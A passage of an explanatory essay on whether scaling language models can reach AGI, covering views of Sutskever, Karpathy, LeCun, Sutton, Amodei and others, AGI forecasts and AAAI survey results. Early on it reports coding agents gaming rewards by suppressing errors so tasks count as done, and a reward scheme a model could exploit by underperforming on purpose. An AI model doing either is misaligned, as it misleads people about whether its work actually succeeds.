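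Rafailov, who works on RL, described the same gap in a talk at the TED AI conference in San Francisco in October. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that for current models, "every day is their first day of the job". A coding agent may study a company's software and add a difficult feature, but the next day it has to study the software again before adding another. He blamed the way developers train models. In RL, a model receives a reward for solving a hard problem, but any general method it found along the way is thrown out before the next problem. The reward also encourages shortcuts. Because a task counts as done if the program keeps running, agents often wrap doubtful code in an instruction to ignore errors, which he compared to duct tape.

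He proposed giving a model an advanced textbook instead of a single problem. The model would work through the chapters and exercises in order, and developers would reward it for improving rather than for the number of problems it solved. For example, they might test it on chapter five with and without the first four chapters, and reward the difference in scores. If the scheme were carelessly designed, a model could increase its reward by doing badly when it had not seen the earlier chapters.

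Rafailov said that current paradigms would not reach AGI "under any scale", but VentureBeat was only partly right to present the talk as a challenge to scaling, because he wanted developers to scale a different task. He thought that most of the network design was already in place, that the right data and objectives were missing, and that general learning algorithms could emerge from large-scale training on them. He still expected to need "a lot of breakthroughs in memory and engineering and data and optimization".

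Karpathy was less confident that longer-term learning would emerge from training. Patel had put a similar idea to him. Models had picked up the ability to learn within a conversation as a by-product of pretraining, so they might pick up longer-term learning if RL rewarded them for remembering things across many sessions. Karpathy doubted this because a model begins each session from the same starting point and, he thought, lacks a mechanism that people have. He suggested that people build up something like a context window during the day, and that during sleep the brain moves some of it into lasting connections. He thought a model would need a stage in which it reviewed what had happened, generated practice material from it and trained on that material, perhaps changing only a small set of weights for each user.

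Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, outlined a similar design in the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, released on December 11, 2025. New information would go into a searchable store, which he compared to episodic memory, and later training would move it into the underlying model. He said this would take changes to algorithms and architecture as well as more data. But he saw no fundamental obstacle to continual learning or to fixing the other weakness he named, reasoning about pictures. Models could recognize a red car and a blue car, for example, but had trouble working out that the car that looked smaller might be larger but farther away.

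Patel showed with a rough calculation that a model loses a great deal of detail when experience is moved into its weights. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights can hold only about 0.07 bits for each token of training text. For each token in its context window, the same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of temporary data, roughly 35 million times as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference in what the model learns, because the temporary data is bulky and much of it may be redundant. But it fits Karpathy's observation that models answer questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in the context window. He compared the knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago.

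Karpathy also saw a problem, separate from catastrophic forgetting, with training a model on its own reflections. If a model is asked to think about a chapter, the result looks reasonable, but ten attempts give nearly the same result. He said ChatGPT has about three jokes. A model that trains on too much of this text gets worse. Developers could push it to vary its output, but then it might drift into rare words or an invented language. Karpathy had not run these experiments himself, and he thought the problem might not be very deep.

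In January 2026 Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Kantrowitz that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Google had just released Personal Intelligence, a feature that puts a user's data into the context window. Hassabis called it a first baby step and said the model itself would ideally change over time. The best precedent he offered was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from scratch. He acknowledged that games are much easier than the messy real world and that nobody yet knew whether the same techniques would work there.

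Sutskever thought that learning on the job changed what the goal should be. He argued that people had adopted the term AGI in reaction to narrow programs, such as chess programs that could do nothing else, and that pretraining strengthened the idea of generality because it improved everything at once. In his view, the term and pretraining together led people to imagine a finished system that could already do every job. By that standard, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have some basic skills and learn the rest. His "superintelligent 15-year-old" would also have to learn by trial and error after release.

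Patel said that many copies of such a learner could take different jobs and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do, so one model might become able to do every job in the economy without anyone improving its design. Sutskever thought that very rapid economic growth could follow, but that its speed was hard to predict.

### Fewer facts, better thinking

Karpathy complained that models could not remember what users told them. He wanted a model to keep what it learned from a particular user or job, but to forget much of what it had memorized from the internet.

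In his view, pretraining fills a network with facts and also builds procedures for solving problems and picking up patterns. He thought the facts got in the way, as when the coding agents kept returning to the usual method for coordinating chips. People are poor at memorizing, which he considered an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns. He hoped researchers could strip out most of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that could reason, plan, recognize what it did not know and look it up.

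Karpathy guessed that a good core might need only about a billion parameters, while the leading models of the time had around a trillion. He said that random pages from a pretraining dataset are mostly garbage, such as strings of stock symbols. A network has to be very large to compress all that, and most of its capacity goes to "memory work instead of cognitive work". Developers could use better models to help select better text, then train smaller models on it. Patel thought that even a billion was too high, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, was already better than the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion.

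That trend supports Karpathy's claim that much of a large model's size is unnecessary for good performance. It doesn't show that reasoning can be separated from knowledge, because a 20-billion-parameter model still contains a huge number of facts. A doctor who had to look up what a kidney does would reason badly about kidney disease. Karpathy accepted a milder version of this point, saying that a model needs some basic knowledge because otherwise it would spend all its time looking things up and could not think in its head.

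### How much longer, and how much more scale

Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said the field was now back to research, "just with big computers". He was unsure what to call the newer methods. Companies were spending heavily on RL, and he preferred to ask whether that was the most productive use of their computers.

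Sutskever argued that new ideas do not need the largest machines. He and his colleagues had trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, on two GPUs. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs. Patel replied that the Transformer had become standard only after it succeeded at increasingly large scales, and Sutskever agreed. Researchers may find a promising idea with a small experiment but still need a large one to tell it apart from the many ideas that work only at small scale.

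When Patel asked how training would have to change for models to learn as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Outsiders therefore cannot assess his remedy. He estimated that a system that could learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was "5 to 20" years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He did not explain how he reached this estimate.

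Three days after the interview he posted a correction. The Decoder, which described it as walking back his comments, reported that he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He had already said most of this in the interview, including that the current approach would continue to improve and yet not be "it". But he had also said that the approach would "go some distance and then peter out", and had gone along with Patel's talk of companies stalling, and he withdrew this in the correction. His revised position is harder to test, because steady progress no longer counts against it.

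Karpathy estimated that agents able to work like an employee or an intern were a decade away. In October 2025, he said that existing agents were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, could not use a computer well and did not learn continually. He had watched predictions about AI succeed and fail for some 15 years, and the remaining problems seemed to him solvable but difficult. He said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

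He thought data, hardware and algorithms would all have to improve together to fill the gap, and did not expect one great discovery to do it. He drew this conclusion from an exercise in which he rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that the French researcher Yann LeCun published in 1989. With algorithms developed over the following 33 years, he quickly cut its errors in half, but to go further he needed ten times the training data and much longer training. He guessed that in ten years developers would still be training giant neural networks in broadly the same way.

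In a December 4 interview reported in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), Hassabis guessed that AGI would require "one or two more big breakthroughs" in addition to scaling. He meant ideas as important as the Transformer or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go. In January he told Kantrowitz that the breakthroughs would probably concern continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but he leaned against that view. Both times, he put AGI five to ten years away.

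His colleague Legg sounded much more optimistic a week after the Axios interview. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Most of the difference comes from their definitions. Legg's minimal AGI can do the mental work that people typically can. Hassabis requires AGI to be able to do everything the best human minds have done, including coming up with a theory as original as general relativity, and to have physical skill as well. Legg called something close to that "full AGI" and expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, within Hassabis's range.

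Hassabis then shortened his forecast several times. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called AGI within five years very likely and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 was possible, and he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. 澎湃新闻 reports that his forecast was three to five years in June and that in October he told *The Wall Street Journal* two to three years, while still defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In less than a year, the earliest date in his range moved about two years closer and the latest about six.

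Hassabis may have shortened his forecast while still believing that breakthroughs were missing, either because he expected them sooner or because he thought DeepMind had already found one. In October he said he saw difficult problems ahead but no insurmountable ones, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome. But greater confidence in the existing path fits better with a possibility he had thought less likely in January, that scaling and refining known ideas might be enough.

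### The missing abilities and the forecasts

| Speaker | Date | What was missing | Timeline and later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 6, 2025 | Learning continuously after release, perhaps among other things | Gave no date for AGI; by late 2025 wished people could agree that it had already gone by |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | October 2025 | Continual learning, computer use, handling more kinds of input, and more intelligence in general | About a decade until agents can work like an employee |
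| Rafael Rafailov, Thinking Machines Lab | October 2025 | Learning from experience | Gave no date |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 25, 2025 | Reliable generalization, and with it the ability to learn as people do | 5 to 20 years until a system learns as well as a person; on November 28 added that current methods would not stall |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | December 4, 2025, and January 2026 | One or two breakthroughs, probably in continual learning, memory, use of context, and long-term planning | 5 to 10 years; around 2030 or possibly 2029 (May 2026); 3 to 5 years (June 2026); 2 to 3 years (October 2026) |
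| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 11, 2025 | Continual learning and visual reasoning | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after it |

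## How large a change researchers expected

Hassabis forecast "one or two more big breakthroughs", and Karpathy forecast "three or four or five more" changes to training. It is more useful to compare how much of today's models each researcher would keep, because similar numbers of breakthroughs could leave very different amounts in place.

### Four sizes of change

| Expected change | What developers would keep | What they would change |
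|---|---|---|
| No new idea | The language model, its training methods and its fixed weights after release | The amount of computing, data, practice tasks and context |
| An addition | The language model and most of its training | A new part, such as a memory that later training moves into the weights |
| A new training method | Large neural networks, perhaps with text pretraining as a starting point | How the network learns from examples and from its own attempts |
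| Replacement | Neural networks in some form, perhaps with a language model for talking | The core of the system, which would no longer be a predictor of text |

Legg's searchable store would be an addition. Hassabis also leaned toward additions, though he allowed that scaling alone might be enough. Rafailov wanted a new training method that would keep most of the network design but change the data and objectives. Karpathy also expected new training algorithms, for what would still be giant neural networks. Sutskever probably belongs with them, but he kept his remedy secret, so it could be a replacement. Altman named a missing ability without proposing how to supply it, so he could fit almost any of these categories.

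These categories describe how much developers would discard, not how long the work would take. Yann LeCun, who wanted to replace the current approach, said in July 2025 that it would take at least five years to be on a good path to human-level AI, and probably more than ten. Karpathy wanted a smaller change but also expected it to take about a decade.

### LeCun's case for predicting the world instead of text

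Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying in May 2025 that researchers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", or large language models. Two months later, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he complained that people had shortened his view to a soundbite. He considered language models useful, and a dead end only for reaching human-level AI. He would keep them for turning thoughts into language, but he believed another kind of system would have to produce those thoughts, because language models could not really understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason or plan to the extent he wanted.

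One of LeCun's reasons was that a language model runs its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. When limited to a one-word answer, the model uses as much computing to decide whether seven is odd as to decide whether a bridge will stand. He wanted a system that could search for an answer for as long as the question required.

Reasoning models partly address this objection, since they write out more steps for harder questions. LeCun would presumably respond that people do most of their thinking without words, by imagining scenarios. He made an exception for mathematics and perhaps coding, where people write their steps down. The remaining, narrower dispute is whether written steps work well enough for other kinds of thinking.

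LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a set of slides for a September talk at New York University, made a mathematical argument that models of this kind are "doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

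With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

The slides state the assumption of independence, but the formula also treats every wrong turn as permanent. Models often abandon a failed approach and start again. Suppose that after a mistake, each further token has a probability c of getting the model back on track. In a long answer, the chance that the model is on track at any point then settles near c/(c + e). If c is one in a hundred and e is still one in a thousand, that comes to 91%, however long the answer is. So the argument depends on how well models catch their own mistakes, which the formula doesn't measure.

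LeCun also estimated that a four-year-old has received more data than a large language model. The model is trained on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years and has 2 million optic nerve fibers, each carrying roughly one byte per second, for a total of 1.1 × 10^14 bytes.

Sutskever had said almost the opposite, that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on. If visual input counts in full, children are not especially efficient learners and developers mainly need richer data, but if it counts for little, developers need a better learning method. Raw bytes are a poor measure of visual input because most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before. People blind from birth also learn to talk and reason well, which is hard to explain if vision supplies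 most of the data intelligence requires.

LeCun thought that training a language model on video would fail, because a language model chooses from a finite list of tokens and there is no such list of possible next frames. In almost 20 years of work on video prediction, he had found that a network trained to predict every detail learned little of use, because most details are unpredictable. He gave the example of the audience he was speaking to, which he couldn't see. He could guess that most of the seats were full, but not what each person looked like or the texture of the carpet. He said that a network that must predict such things "basically gives up".

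His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns what the system observes into an abstract representation, which is a set of numbers that leaves out unpredictable details. A second network predicts the representation of what comes next. For a ball rolling off a table, the representation might include the ball's position and speed but omit the grain of the wood. The first network could make prediction trivial by giving everything the same representation, so training also has to push the representations to carry information. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that this is difficult, because researchers have no way to guarantee a minimum amount of information.

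A JEPA that also takes actions as input is a world model, meaning it predicts what would happen if the system took those actions. To plan, the system represents its current situation, predicts the result of a possible sequence of actions, and measures how far that result is from the goal. It then searches for the sequence that gets closest to the goal without breaking any safety constraints. In LeCun's example, a person in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. A high-level model plans large steps, such as getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for a lower-level model, which plans to go down to the street and hail a taxi.

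The working examples in the slides were much smaller tasks than planning a trip to Paris. One system planned how to move a rope, push an object and get through a simple maze. LeCun's list of unsolved problems included training world models on a large scale, planning at several levels and planning with an inaccurate model, which are most of what the Paris trip requires. His specific alternative was still far from replacing a language model, but he advised anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models at all. Brown University (2026) reports that in April 2026 he was still calling the industry's bet that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

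### Sutton's case for goals and experience

Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, gave a different reason for replacing language models in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview. He wanted a machine that learns what happens when it acts, whereas a language model learns what a person said in a given situation.

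Patel objected that language models do make predictions, since you can ask one how a user is likely to reply. Sutton answered that the model would give a reasonable answer but would not change if the user then did something else. For him, a prediction only counts if the learner adjusts when it turns out to be wrong. Patel pointed out that pretraining does this, since the model learns by predicting the next token and adjusting to its errors. But Sutton thought the next token shows the model what to say, not how the world will respond.

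He also thought that language models lacked goals, and that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". Without a goal, no answer is better than another, so nothing that happens after release can show whether the model was right. He didn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because it doesn't affect which tokens arrive.

Patel then asked about models trained with RL to solve Olympiad mathematics problems. Sutton conceded that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He said that mathematics was a special case, closer to planning, whereas an agent can learn the consequences of actions in the physical world only by acting. This concession weakens his argument considerably. If RL can supply a goal in mathematics, it might do so wherever someone can score the result. The remaining objection is that current models stop learning from results once they are released.

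Sutton's alternative is an agent that learns throughout its life from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. It has a policy for choosing actions, a value function, a way of perceiving its current state, and a model of what its actions will lead to. The value function can help the agent learn even when rewards are long delayed. Someone building a company may wait ten years for the payoff, but each sign of progress raises the estimated chance of success, and that increase reinforces the steps that led to it.

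The agent would learn mostly from its sensations, which improve its model of the world even when it receives no reward. This is one answer to Karpathy's complaint about learning through a straw, because the agent doesn't depend on a single reward for everything it learns.

Patel agreed that future systems would need to learn from experience, but asked why they couldn't start from a language model. Sutton saw no reason in principle why they couldn't, but he objected on historical grounds. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he had argued that AI methods built on human knowledge tend to lose eventually to general methods that make better use of computing. He thought researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach, and he expected the same to happen with language models. He favors examples like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by learning from its own games without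 human ones.

Go is unusually forgiving, though, because losing a game does almost no harm. Human knowledge is more valuable where mistakes can do serious harm, as in a hospital, so the history of board games may be a poor guide to the best starting point for most jobs.

Sutton also acknowledged a gap in his own approach. Asked about transferring what a system has learned from one situation to another, he said, "We don't have any methods that are good at that." Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, finds a solution to the problems the network has seen. When several solutions would work, nothing in gradient descent favors one that also works on new problems. Researchers get good generalization by trying different designs until one has it. This applies to RL agents as much as to language models, so learning from experience would not resolve Sutskever's main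 complaint.

Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, had published a milder version of the idea in April 2025 in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expected agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own interactions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of human ratings. Developers could pursue much of this program by training existing networks in a new way.

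LeCun and Sutton would replace language models with different systems. Both want a system that can predict the consequences of its actions, but LeCun's slides show that he recommends abandoning reinforcement learning (RL) in favor of planning, and using RL only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. Sutton, by contrast, calls RL "basic AI".

### The case that scaling is enough

Amodei defended scaling with some caution in November 2024. By January 2026 he was more confident, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the public decides every few months either that AI is hitting a wall or that some breakthrough will change everything, while the underlying trend has been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do. He expected powerful AI to resemble today's language models, but allowed that it might have a different architecture or be trained differently.

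Amodei's fullest explanation is in Patel's *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026. He said he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute". The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little and that progress depends on seven factors: the amount of computing, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as training grows, and two factors concerned with keeping the calculations numerically stable. He said that RL was now scaling just as pretraining had, on a wide variety of tasks and not only mathematics contests.

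Amodei had an answer to Sutskever's worry about narrow practice. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, learned from a small, narrow collection of fiction and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things it had not practiced. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, which is a crude form of linear regression. Amodei thought RL was going through the same transition, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, Sutskever's comparison to a student who practices one subject for 10,000 hours applies only to an early stage of RL.

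Amodei accepted that models need far more text than people do. He called this a genuine puzzle but guessed that it didn't matter. He thought pretraining serves partly the same purpose as evolution and partly the same purpose as a person's own learning, so comparing it with either alone is misleading.

He took a similar view of continual learning. Pretraining and RL give a model much broader knowledge than any person has, and its context window lets it read a million tokens, which would take a person days or weeks. He said these two things "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two. One route he mentioned was to make context windows longer, which he described as an engineering problem.

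Patel was not persuaded. He had tried using models to pick the best clips from his interviews and rated their work about seven out of ten. A human editor would improve over six months by learning his taste and his audience's, but he had no similar way to improve a model. Amodei pointed out that programmers rarely complain that a coding agent hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code itself records most of what a newcomer needs to know.

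Amodei thought an AI editor could build a similar record by watching old episodes, reading viewers' comments, studying earlier edits and asking questions. So the two disagree mainly about how much of what people learn on the job can be recovered from records and conversation. Nearly all of it seems recoverable for code, but an editor's sense of when a pause has gone on too long may be harder to recover from files.

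Google's researchers also defended pretraining. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini team and Sutskever's co-author on the 2014 paper, credited the improvement to better pretraining and post-training and said he saw no walls ahead. His claim was about improving the training method as well as scaling it up. Sutskever told Patel that Gemini's developers appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, but he still expected the data to run out. According to gdymind's unofficial notes from a session with the Gemini team at NeurIPS 2025, one speaker did not "quite buy" that the data would run out, because Gemini had used only a portion of the available video.

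The main argument for scaling is that AI has repeatedly overcome weaknesses that people took for permanent limits, which is a reason to doubt the next such claim. Amodei recalled that three years earlier, AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026, some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to it.

The best reply is that scale alone did not overcome those weaknesses. As models progressed from arithmetic to software, developers added RL and taught them to write out their reasoning. Lockwood, commenting on Amodei's essay, compares this to Moore's law, the forecast of steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which people reinterpreted so that it would still hold. Sutskever noted that the industry had already moved from one type of scaling to another, and said of the newer work on RL,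 "I wouldn't even call it scaling."

Amodei can fairly reply that his 2017 document covered RL from the start, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* doubts that he is rewriting history. But the broad version of his hypothesis is hard to refute. It requires an objective that keeps working as training grows, and someone has to invent that objective. If Sutskever discovered a new one that worked at large scale, both men could say they were right.

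The record is also better evidence about some weaknesses than others. More training can improve a skill such as arithmetic. But continual learning depends partly on how developers build and run the system, and more pretraining doesn't make a model's weights update during use. Scale might make that limitation unimportant, as Amodei expects, but past success with arithmetic is only weak evidence that it will.

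Both sides also appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*. Amodei described its message as basically the same as his own hypothesis, while Sutton, who wrote it, expects language models to become the next example of the failure it describes. They disagree over whether training on text counts as using more data and computing, which the essay recommends, or as building in human knowledge, which it warns against. Sutton acknowledged that language models do both.

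Amodei put the chance of reaching his "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%. He also had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take only one to three years. Apart from wars and other disruptions, his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he was describing the speed of progress as a warning sign that the industry needed to slow down.

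### What the brain can prove

Several of these researchers appealed to people or animals, most of them as evidence that an ability is possible rather than to argue that AI should copy the brain. Sutskever, for example, called human learning "a proof that it can be done", which leaves open how people do it.

Some researchers went further and borrowed functions of the mind. Karpathy, for example, suggested that models need something like sleep, and Legg proposed a store resembling episodic memory. None of the proposals depended on imitating individual neurons, and an engineer can build a memory that turns daily experience into lasting knowledge without knowing how brain cells do it.

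Sutton gave biology the most weight. He said that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. Patel thought this left out what matters most, the abilities that got humans but not squirrels to the moon. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton accepted the account but considered such imitation a small addition to trial and error.

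Patel, Sutton and LeCun each use infants to support a different training method, so the example of the human brain does little to settle which method is right. Patel sees babies copying the sounds their mothers make. Sutton sees them waving their hands around and finding out what happens. LeCun's slides chart the months in which babies learn that objects are solid and that unsupported things fall, and he takes this as a model for learning by prediction from sensory input.

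### Kuhn's signs of a crisis

The word "paradigm" comes up often in this debate, usually to mean a recipe for building AI. Thomas Kuhn, the historian who made the word famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), used it more specifically. His paradigms begin with an achievement so impressive that a scientific community models its later work on it. Most research then consists of solving puzzles within that framework. A crisis develops when important puzzles go unsolved for too long. Kuhn listed several symptoms of a crisis, including open discontent, a turn to philosophy and debate over fundamentals, a growing number of competing versions of the theory, and a willingness to try anything.

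Some of the discontent researchers voiced in 2025 was long-standing. LeCun had been pursuing video prediction for almost 20 years, and Sutton said he was content to be out of step with his field for decades. They would probably have made much the same complaints in a year when everything was going well. Criticism from Sutskever and Karpathy is better evidence of a change in mood, since both had helped build the method they were criticizing.

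Of Kuhn's signs of a scientific crisis, debate over fundamentals fits best. Sutton and Patel disagreed about whether predicting a token is a prediction about the world and whether it is a goal, and each thought his own view was obvious. Kuhn thought that supporters of rival paradigms often talk past each other, as they did, because they use the same words differently. Sutton also turned to philosophy, another of Kuhn's signs, citing Alan Turing and John McCarthy on the nature of intelligence and calling himself a classicist.

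The other symptoms are harder to find. Researchers had several competing proposals, but Sutskever complained that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left the field with more companies than ideas. He expected researchers to go back to trying one thing after another, which implies that most had not yet done so.

Scaling still worked on the problems its users cared about. Gemini 3 had just improved on its predecessor, and Amodei said he had seen very little that conflicted with his 2017 hypothesis. Kuhn observed that every paradigm has anomalies and that scientists usually tolerate them. They don't give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it, and in 2025 neither LeCun nor Sutton had a system that could do what language models do. Poor generalization looked more like a tolerable anomaly than the start of a crisis.

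Whether any of the proposed changes would be a revolution depends on how broadly one defines the paradigm. If it means large neural networks that learn by gradient descent, LeCun's proposals fit within it, and the image version of JEPA even uses the Transformer. Sutton's fit less clearly, because he doubts that gradient descent leads to good generalization and would eliminate the separate training phase. Under this definition, the new training algorithms that Karpathy wanted would count as ordinary puzzle-solving within the paradigm, even if they took ten years to find.

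## Surveys of AI researchers on scaling

Journalists and podcast hosts seek out famous researchers, so interviews with Sutskever, Karpathy and LeCun can't show whether the rest of the field agreed with them. On that question, people usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI asked its community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey was part of AAAI's Presidential Panel report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025 and written by 24 experienced researchers with help from outside contributors (AAAI, 2025).

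The panel had also identified several of the gaps that the famous speakers criticized later that year. According to The Decoder, it found that current systems had trouble planning far ahead, could not learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events. The problem was therefore already familiar when Altman and Karpathy said that models didn't learn after release. On this evidence, the speakers' views were fairly typical of their field, but the 76% figure is less precise than it looks.

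### 76% of how many people?

AAAI reports that 475 people took part in the survey. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. If all 475 answered the question about scaling, and if they were a random sample of the community, the sampling error at 95% confidence would be

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 475) = 0.038

or about 4 percentage points either way. If AAAI had repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 19 results in 20 would have fallen that close to the true share.

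However, participants could skip topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). AAAI gives no count for its questions on AI agents, but the results, such as 68.86% and 54.49%, are consistent with 167 respondents. The results on ethics and safety are consistent with 160. If 160 people also answered the question on scaling, the sampling error would be almost 7 points, for a range of about 69% to 83%, which is still a clear majority.

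AAAI combined the two negative answers into one figure, so we can't tell how many people chose "very unlikely". We also can't tell how many of the remaining 24% thought scaling would work and how many were undecided.

### Who chose to answer

The formula for sampling error measures only the chance variation in random samples, but AAAI opened the survey to its whole community and counted whoever replied. If the community had been evenly split about scaling, but doubters had been a little over three times as likely to reply, the survey would have found 76% doubters. Ten times as many replies would have cut the calculated error to about 1 point, but the result would still have been 26 points too high.

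There is some reason to suspect this kind of tilt. Many respondents favored symbolic AI, an older approach that relies on explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought a system would need to be at least half symbolic to reason like a person. IBM's *Beyond big models* reports that the company's Francesca Rossi, who led the panel as AAAI's president, similarly expects AGI, if it ever comes, to combine neural networks with structured reasoning. Researchers with this outlook may have been keener to answer AAAI's questions, though none of this means that AAAI worded them unfairly.

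Surveys can also underrepresent skeptics because some decline to take part. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to a survey that included questions about human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later served on the 2025 panel, read the questions and declined to participate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions had existential risk as their starting point. If enough people reacted as he did, those who already took that risk seriously would have been overrepresented among the respondents.

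### What counts as a current approach

"Current AI approaches" could mean larger pretraining runs or everything developers were doing by early 2025, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defines current methods as techniques that people already know, with no "qualitatively new ideas". Respondents using this definition could still disagree about whether a memory that updates a model's weights every night is a new idea or just engineering.

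LeCun wanted to replace language models and Hassabis leaned toward adding one or two breakthroughs to them, yet both could have answered "unlikely". The 76% figure therefore doesn't show how large a change respondents expected. Some press reports read a specific change into the result. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* says AAAI asked whether neural networks alone would be enough, which is a different question. A respondent might doubt scaling and still have hope for a better neural network. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on factual accuracy, 73% rated research on new neural network designs as important or very important.

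Hundreds of survey respondents said that scaling was unlikely to be enough to achieve AGI, though they may still have thought it necessary. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went further, reporting that they thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. It also called the respondents a panel, but the panel had 24 members.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether more computing will keep making models more capable from the question of whether the resulting abilities will be enough for general intelligence. AAAI's wording combines the two, so Sutskever, who expected continued improvement, would have given AAAI the same answer as someone who expected progress to stop the following year.

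"Unlikely" is also vague. One person might mean a 10% chance and another a 40% chance. The word also doesn't indicate when a researcher expects AGI, since someone who thinks scaling alone will fail could still expect a breakthrough within months. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

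A larger survey suggests that many researchers expect AGI whatever they think of scaling. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey run at University College London in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 replies. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% finished it. The survey did not define AGI, and 51% of respondents agreed that it was inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% did neither.

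If 51% of AAAI's respondents had also considered AGI inevitable, as in the other survey, at least 27% would have believed both that AGI was inevitable and that scaling was unlikely to produce it, since 51% and 76% add up to 127%. This is only an illustration, because the two surveys reached different people. Someone who expects researchers to find what is missing can easily hold both beliefs, as Sutskever did.

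### A panel that keeps forecasting

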